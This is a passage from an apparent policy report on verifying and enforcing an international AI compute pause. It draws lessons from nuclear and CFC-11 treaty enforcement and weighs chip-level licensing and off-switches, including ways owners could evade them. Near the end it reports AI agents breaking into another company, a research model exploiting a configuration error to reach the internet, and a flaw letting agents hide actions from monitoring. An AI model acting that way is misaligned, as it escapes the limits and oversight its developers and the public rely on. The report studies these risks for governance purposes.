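In the two IAEA cases, the power to judge is divided. Inspectors and the director general gather and report the evidence, and the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether a country has failed to comply. The Board can cut off the agency's technical aid, but only the General Conference, in which all member states vote, can suspend a member's privileges. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or use force, and each UN member must then carry out the sanctions at home (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing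 dual-use technologies*). Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

### North Korea: the freeze and the bomb

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but IAEA inspectors could not begin checking its nuclear material until 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The inspectors took swabs from equipment and analyzed nuclear waste. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared, but the inspectors could not tell how much more.

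In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it announced that it would leave the NPT. On April 1 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared North Korea noncompliant and reported it to the Security Council.

In resolution 825 of May 11, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards obligations, though it could have imposed sanctions. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, but kept the two sites closed. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The Board then imposed the modest penalty available to it, suspending technical aid other than medical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

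The United States considered sanctions and an air strike on the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but made a deal instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 21, 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium separation plant. In return, it was to receive two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

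The freeze lasted about eight years, and during it North Korea did not separate the plutonium in some 8,000 spent fuel rods stored at the site. Monitoring made this change in conduct possible, because the United States would hardly have sent oil in exchange for a freeze it could not check. But the framework postponed a full accounting of the earlier plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well under way, and construction never reached that stage.

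In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret program to enrich uranium, another way to make bomb material. The oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on January 10, 2003, it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council a second time, and the Council again imposed no sanctions in response.

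North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006, thirteen and a half years after the Board's first finding. Five days after the test, the Council adopted resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and nuclear technology with North Korea. North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017. The inspectors had been right in 1992 that the declaration was false, but the Board and the Council could not agree on a penalty strong enough to stop the program while it was still small.

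### The INF Treaty: a violation with no neutral judge

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites to confirm the destruction. The right to inspect expired in 2001, after which each side depended on its own satellites and intelligence services.

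In July 2014 the US State Department declared that Russia had violated the INF Treaty by testing a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. It first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile ground launcher. Either kind of test could pass as lawful alone, much as a training run divided among four companies might stay below a compute threshold at each. According to Coats, Russia had completed the test program by 2015, so most of the work was done when the United States announced the violation.

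No international inspectorate or court had authority over the dispute. The two governments could discuss complaints in a commission set up by the treaty, but the commission could not decide anything without Russia's agreement. Russia could also have vetoed action by the Security Council. The United States could therefore negotiate, impose its own penalties on Russia, or leave the treaty.

The United States negotiated for more than four years, raising the matter at least 30 times by its own count. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies that it held responsible for the missile, and began research on a ground-launched missile. Russia denied the violation, saying that the 9M729 could not fly 500 kilometers, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.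 The United States had released little of its evidence, and its NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018.

That same day, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The response was restorative, in Iklé's terms. It freed the United States from the treaty's limits, but Russia kept its new missile, the 9M729.

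Weak verification does not obviously explain this failure. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification, using factors such as the number of inspection methods allowed and the depth of inspectors' access. The INF Treaty ranked third, with about 54 points out of 100, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth, with 49. Both have collapsed. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they credit the INF Treaty for inspections that had ended long before the violation. Even so, they suggest that thorough verification does little to hold an agreement together once a major party wants to leave. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest verification systems mainly to political conditions in which both sides could demand the same access.

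The two countries' next nuclear agreement, New START, shows that monitoring can break down while both sides still accept the limits. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, shortly after the United States had declared it noncompliant. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Wasil and colleagues note that both governments still promised to stay within the limits on warheads and launchers, though without inspections neither could fully confirm that the other was complying.

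### Iran: automatic sanctions, air strikes and lost access

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions.

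The United States left that deal in 2018, although IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Inspectors could not make Washington stay by reporting compliance, just as they could not have made any government respond by reporting a violation. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits as American sanctions intensified.

By 2025 the IAEA was monitoring Iran's declared nuclear material and investigating uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA Board's June 12 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully in the investigation constituted noncompliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, so nobody could check whether Iran had broken this more important rule. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams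 Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 governments voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained.

The Board did not immediately report Iran to the Security Council and left the timing for a later decision. DW reported that Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow.

#### The strikes and the end of inspections

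Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. Neither the IAEA nor the Security Council had authorized the attacks. The Board's resolution had supported a diplomatic solution, and the timing alone does not show that it caused Israel's attack. Still, a monitor can be drawn into the political dispute over an attack that it has no power to order or prevent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Tehran later accused him of providing arguments for the war in his reports, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026).

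The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the agency knew to be operating, which no inspection could have done. The strikes also ended the agency's access. It stopped inspections and had withdrawn all its staff by the end of June for their safety. On July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it.

The most pressing unknown was a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons. By an IAEA measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which has the same title as the resolution, said access had lapsed for more than two and a half months.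 Iran had allowed inspectors back only to the Bushehr power plant.

#### How the UN sanctions returned

Britain, France and Germany had a separate power under the 2015 deal, known as snapback, which the Security Council created in resolution 2231 when it endorsed the deal. A party to the deal could notify the Council of a significant breach, and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025).

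A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback it could instead veto continued relief, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions by voting no. The three governments started the procedure in August. On September 19, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to United Nations records. The sanctions returned on September 27.

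The three governments had offered to delay the return of UN sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and addressed its uranium stockpile. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes their complaint that Iran "did not engage seriously." Neither the threat of sanctions nor their return brought the inspectors back.

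Earlier that month, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran moved to suspend the arrangement after the sanctions returned, and formally cancelled it in November 2025, when the Board passed another resolution asking for information about the uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

Russia and China also dispute the legal basis for continued Council action. China's representative told the Council that resolution 2231 had expired on October 18, 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. Sanctions need governments to apply them, so even when a procedure bypasses the veto, the countries that would have used the veto can still resist.

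#### Access in 2026

Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites when a second war began on February 28, 2026. In June, the Board recorded in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy its noncompliance. On September 9, almost 15 months after the original finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. It had put off this step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

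The report gave the Council another opportunity to act but did not oblige it to. Russia and China voted against the referral in Vienna, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act. When Grossi came to brief the Council on October 27, Russia and China tried to block the meeting itself. They lost the vote 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and couldn't veto the meeting because vetoes don't apply to votes on the agenda.

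Grossi told the Council that satellite images showed no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, but that "nothing replaces access to the facilities" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). Satellites can reveal construction at a known enrichment plant, but they are much less useful for finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium that someone may have moved. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has not been able to check.

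In the quarter before its Board's November meeting, the IAEA carried out inspections in Iran only at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Western governments insist that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning to other sites. Iran says the strikes have made safe access impossible, and has offered to resume inspections only as part of a broader diplomatic agreement. On November 29 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

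Since the finding, Iran has lost the use of its known enrichment plants because two governments bombed them, and it has become much less open to inspection. Whether it is further from a nuclear weapon depends largely on the missing uranium.

### CFC-11: a violation that mostly stopped

CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out its production worldwide by 2010. The Protocol has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA, and governments report their own production. But the gas mixes into the atmosphere, so scientists can measure it from other countries.

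In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, give or take 5,000, or roughly 25%. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the chemical again. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

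Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the source a year later. They combined readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds had carried the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Other regions had too few stations to locate the rest.

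Air samples could trace CFC-11 emissions to a region but not to a factory. Some of the missing detail came from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

The Chinese government had direct authority over these companies. Other members of the Protocol could ask China to explain itself, and could ultimately withhold funding or suspend its privileges under the treaty. They pressed China for answers at their meeting in November 2018 but never formally declared it noncompliant. Chinese officials questioned whether the small quantities of CFC-11 they had found could account for the measured emissions. They still inspected foam makers across the country, seized illegal stocks, demolished illegal plants and tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11.

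Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tons, close to the 2008–2012 average. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tons, some 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level. The timing fits China's crackdown well, though publicity may have scared some producers into stopping before officials arrived. Scientists used the same kind of measurement to detect the violation and to confirm that it had largely ended.

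### Why the CFC-11 case went better, and what differs for AI

Small manufacturers took the profits from the illegal CFC-11. The Chinese government gained almost nothing and faced embarrassment abroad over a treaty it had supported and been paid to implement, so once it knew about the violation, enforcing the rule served its own interests. In North Korea, Russia and Iran, the governments responsible for stopping the prohibited activity were conducting it themselves. If China had wanted CFC-11 for a military program, the air samples at Gosan would have shown the same emissions, but the factories would probably have stayed open.

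Either companies or governments could violate a compute pause. A government that wants the pause to succeed could shut down a cloud company that secretly exceeded the limit, as China shut down the foam suppliers. This would be politically harder than it was for CFC-11 because a leading AI company may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and influence the officials who regulate it. If the government itself ordered the violation, the three weapons cases are the closer comparison.

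Cheating is also worth far more in AI. A foam maker that used CFC-11 saved some money on ingredients, while a company or state that trains a much better model than its rivals might gain a large market share or a military advantage. This means G is larger in the earlier model of deterrence, so a penalty has to be larger or more certain to outweigh it. The reputational pressure that got the Chinese government to act on CFC-11 might be much too weak for AI.

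Foam makers could also switch to other chemicals. Some of these cost more, and some were themselves subject to a phase-out, but they let a factory obey the ban and keep selling insulation. During a pause, AI companies could still sell their existing models, improve the software around them and train smaller ones. These substitutes would satisfy many customers, but not a government or company that wanted to be ahead of everyone else, because no lawful product can replace a lead over competitors who are keeping to the same limit.

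The method used to detect CFC-11 would not work for AI compute either. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's permission, and China could not expel them. Checking what AI chips compute requires the kind of access that Iran and North Korea withdrew from nuclear inspectors. Baker thinks that research on inspecting chips without exposing secrets, along with an early, limited verification system, could make the challenges of AI verification comparable to those that nuclear monitors have managed. Even if Baker is right, AI monitors would be in the same position as the inspectors at Yongbyon in 1992, who detected North Korea's false declaration but depended on governments to act on it.

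Delay also did less harm in the CFC-11 case. Emissions began to rise after 2012, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and it had largely reversed by 2019. Six or seven years of extra emissions slowed the ozone layer's recovery without ruining it. Among the weapons cases, the Agreed Framework came 18 months after the Board's finding, and snapback took three and a half months even though nobody could veto it. Both took longer than the 29 days that the 10-megawatt data center would need to reach 10^25 FLOP.

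Even after the successful crackdown, much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside the foam in walls and refrigerators, and it will leak out slowly for decades. Engineers can collect some of it when they demolish a building, whereas inspectors could hardly be sure of finding every copy of a trained model.

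## Could the chips enforce the pause themselves?

The inspectors at Yongbyon could test a reactor's fuel and waste, but they could not switch the reactor off. Monitors might be able to switch off AI chips, because a designer can include a circuit that stops a chip unless somebody keeps granting permission. A monitoring platform connected to such a circuit could enforce a pause as well as verify it.

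### Licenses that run out

In offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it holds a current digital license. The chip needs no internet connection, because the license can arrive by email or on a storage device. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple version that uses the chip's firmware, the built-in code that controls the hardware:

1. A regulator writes a license for one chip, stating how many clock cycles it may run, and signs it with a secret digital key.
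2. The owner loads the license onto the chip.
3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is for this chip and is unused, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 typically runs at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license lasts just under a week. Suppose the 10,000 H100s in the example data center need such licenses, and the platform reports on day 30 that their run has passed 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator issues no more licenses, the chips stop by about day 37, when the run has reached at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

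Licensing also means that delay no longer helps the violator, because the run stops unless somebody renews the licenses.

However, the meter counts cycles the same way whether a chip is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Withholding a license stops both, so the regulator still needs the platform to identify operators that have broken the rule. Ansari describes a milder version from RAND, in which a chip without a current license drops to 1% of its performance.

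Offline licensing might also work on chips that customers already own. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, reject older versions, and record used licenses in memory that the owner cannot alter. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has these features, though Petrie could not tell how much secure memory is free for recording licenses. In 2024, Petrie thought that a proof of concept might take three months and deployment a year. The change would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limit that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to detect mining specifically.

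Owners would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making their warranties and future chip purchases depend on it. Owners could also save up licenses. Five unused licenses per chip would last the full 29-day run, so Petrie wants each chip to provide proof that its old licenses have been used before the regulator issues more.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

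A license in firmware is only as secure as the check that keeps out altered firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of that check so that the chip accepts a false signature.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. When the power comes on, the block has an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. If the authority signs it, the block verifies the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. The block generates a new number each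 time, so an old license cannot be reused.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. Nobody could reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room, but the chip's allowance would still run out.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Having that many blocks makes physical attacks much harder. If an attack safely disabled each block 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would disable all 10,000 on only about one chip in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). But a flaw in the shared design could unlock every block at once, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

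Security blocks would stop every kind of work when permission ends, as the firmware license does. They could be built only into new chips. Compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers already exist, but Petrie reports no chip that combines them in this way. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors would be too few once engineers added protection against voltage attacks and attempts to infer secrets from power use.

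### A processor that checks the work

A compute pause would let data centers keep serving customers, so the ideal switch would stop only the banned training. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware called flexHEG that might do this. It places the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure. In one version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which checks the work against a set of rules and can block whatever breaks them.

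To apply a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the processor has to count operations across thousands of chips that exchange partial results. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each processor keeps a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to its data, and attaches the list of counts to everything it sends. The receiving processor compares that list with its own, keeps the higher count for each chip, and adds up the results.

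Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time and get 5,000. If each chip instead kept a list with a separate count for every chip, A would get the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

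An operator might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it as ordinary data into what it claims is a new run. To counter this, the processor could require an auditor's signed explanation for any large amount of incoming data, or delay the data for months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay at each restart, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. The same check would obstruct four companies that tried to split one run among themselves, because each would have to explain the model it received from the previous one.

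Guarantee processors could require a firmware update every three months, for example, and block the chip or fall back to a simple set of restrictive rules if none arrived. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors erase the chips' secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

The same hardware could verify compliance without blocking anything. It would issue a signed statement that a run stayed under the limit, without disclosing the exact count. Verification also demands less of the enclosure. Tampering only has to leave traces that an inspector can find later, whereas enforcing a limit requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an intruder can get around the rules.

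A guarantee processor can enforce only rules that depend on the computation itself. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in software, which looks the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A FLOP limit avoids this problem because it depends only on the amount of computation.

### How long would it take?

The only flexHEG hardware Petrie and Aarne report is a prototype for taking high-resolution power measurements. They wanted a full system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari put embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses in the same "requires R&D" category as flexHEG and on-chip metering. Ansari gave remote disablement the same technical rating but classed it as politically speculative.

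Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take about 4 more years. If work began in January 2027, chips with these mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated flexHEG hardware would take a similar time, 3.7 to 7.9 years, to displace other chips at the frontier.

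Adding parts to existing machines could be faster. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers, and think deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

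Until then, developers could still use older chips to get around the limit. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could carry out about 70 runs of 10^27 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 100 days. Firmware updates and new network cards could bring many of these chips under control, but only if somebody finds them, and the owner of a hidden cluster would be unlikely to report it.

### Who would hold the keys?

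A chip that stops at 10^25 FLOP applies a limit that people chose and can change. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare such limits to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying their staff. Withholding prevents some evasion, but a legislature still sets the rate, and auditors still check the accounts. Similarly, an off-switch on a chip carries out a decision made in advance, and some authority has to answer for it. Petrie's paper on off-switches leaves open who that should be, mentioning domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

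The manufacturer could most easily run the system, because it already signs the firmware and knows each chip's identity. Petrie argues against letting it decide who gets a license, since a company might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. It could still distribute licenses that a regulator had approved, but the manufacturer, or anyone else with its firmware key, would be able to sign firmware that ignores licenses.

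A single government could act faster and has the legal authority to refuse. It could stop a private company at home or a foreign buyer that depended on its chips. But it would have little reason to stop its own military program, and a foreign government would have no assurance that it would.

Several governments could share control by requiring more than one signature. Suppose that five governments each hold one key.

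| Signatures needed for a license | Who can keep chips running | Who can stop them by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any government | Only all five together |
| 3 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 | Only all five together | Any government |

If the chips need a signature from only one of the five governments, a government can license its own violation. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, but it lets any one government shut down everybody's data centers by refusing to sign. The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal gave each permanent member of the Security Council a similar power over sanctions relief. Requiring three signatures stops any government from doing either alone, though three allies could still license one another's violations or disable a rival's chips.

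The number of signatures required also affects security. If a license needs signatures from three of five keys, a thief must steal three keys to forge one, and a saboteur must destroy three to block new licenses. Requiring all five makes theft harder, but losing a single key could then disable every chip.

Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different requirements for different decisions, for example a large majority to replace the whole rulebook and a smaller one to adjust a number within set bounds. Ansari notes that nobody has settled how to choose the signers or what should happen when one fails to respond. Shared control would make it difficult for even a powerful state to abandon the agreement suddenly. But as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a state that can make chips could leave gradually by making them without the guarantee processor.

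### What the owner can do with physical access

A switch inside a chip has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker, including companies trying to avoid licensing costs and well-funded groups outside government. The companies would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can deal with many of these. The well-funded groups could also disturb the chip's voltage or infer secrets from its power use.

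A state laboratory could open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari is more worried that a state might insert a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per chip.

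Ansari concludes that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups and leaves evidence if a state breaks in. This standard is sensible for verification, but a switch is also meant to stop a prohibited run. If a state openly unlocks 10,000 chips, the platform can report the violation, but the run will continue.

### When a switch fails or falls into the wrong hands

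Data centers also run services that people depend on, so a missed license renewal could shut down a hospital's software along with a banned training run. Petrie's off-switch design guards against this with backup keys in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licenses that last for days, giving operators time to restore a broken connection.

Longer licenses make outages less dangerous but enforcement slower. In a week, the example data center could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the limit. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform more than 25 times the limit in the same time. Large sites would therefore need licenses lasting hours, or hardware that counts FLOP and stops the run directly.

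Buyers may also distrust a switch that works perfectly. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied having any backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog on August 5 that its chips did not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He also rejected comparisons with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them.

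The flexHEG proposals, published shortly before this dispute, address some of these concerns. Petrie and colleagues want a design that anyone can audit rather than a secret backdoor, and the circuit that destroys a chip after tampering could not be triggered remotely. Requiring several signatures would mean that stealing one key was not enough. Owners could also voluntarily lock their own chips for a fixed period, and others could verify the lock. Two governments might use this to commit themselves to a one-year pause without giving anyone permanent power to shut down their data centers.

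These answers address the hacking concerns better than the political ones, because a license that a foreign government can decline to renew gives that government much the same power as a remote kill switch. Petrie suggested in 2024 that chipmakers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. That would work only if those customers wanted the licensed chips, and China could use Huawei's instead.

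Petrie and colleagues concede that states may see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and that such rules could be less stable than verification alone. They think either arrangement could last. They summarize a simple model from the companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), in which an agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

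- Detection is fast enough that a state breaking the agreement has no more than a 75% chance of winning the race.
- The states believe that uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.
- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

At those limits, and with defeat and catastrophe both worth zero, racing is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the balance of power. A state would be almost indifferent between racing and keeping that balance. If it valued winning at three times the balance of power, it would race, and verification would only let its rivals see that it had begun.

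### How far does a switch change the claim?

A platform that can only report violations cannot enforce a pause. If it can also withhold licenses, or if the chips already apply the limit, the platform and chips together can enforce the pause by stopping a run without waiting for police, a court or a power company. This could deter cheating even if it sometimes failed. In the earlier model of a violator's decision, with a 90% chance of detection and a 10% chance of a penalty, cheating stops being worthwhile once a detected run has more than about a 71% chance of being stopped in time.

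That holds only for chips that contain the switch, and only while its protections work and the keyholders will let it operate. A violator can look for chips that fail one of these conditions, such as old chips in a hidden cluster, new chips from a domestic factory, or licensed chips whose own government will keep signing their licenses. On those chips, the chance of stopping the run falls back toward zero, and deterrence again depends on how other governments respond to a violation.

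## What can companies and domestic regulators be made to do?

A company can stop its own training without a switch inside its chips, because its engineers control the software that starts and stops each job. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in the summer of 2026, though no law required it, and each decided when to start again.

### Pauses that companies begin and end themselves

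After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training runs continued.

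OpenAI wrote that these measures came at great cost and delayed its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also set its staff a deadline that few regulators could meet. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

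However, OpenAI also wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. A second pause began on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements could have believed that training was still paused.

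Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

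Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had paused training on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) for several weeks. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review.

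OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much restraint was needed. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

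These examples show that stopping is technically easy for a company that wants to stop, and that a competitor need not follow, though none of them was a compute pause. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within one company, which the company can do alone, from pacing across the industry, which requires companies and government to coordinate.

### What embedded evaluators can see

The embedded evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September began work at Anthropic within about a month. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants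 outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's work. Faculty is owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter by a group of evaluators arguing against such ties.

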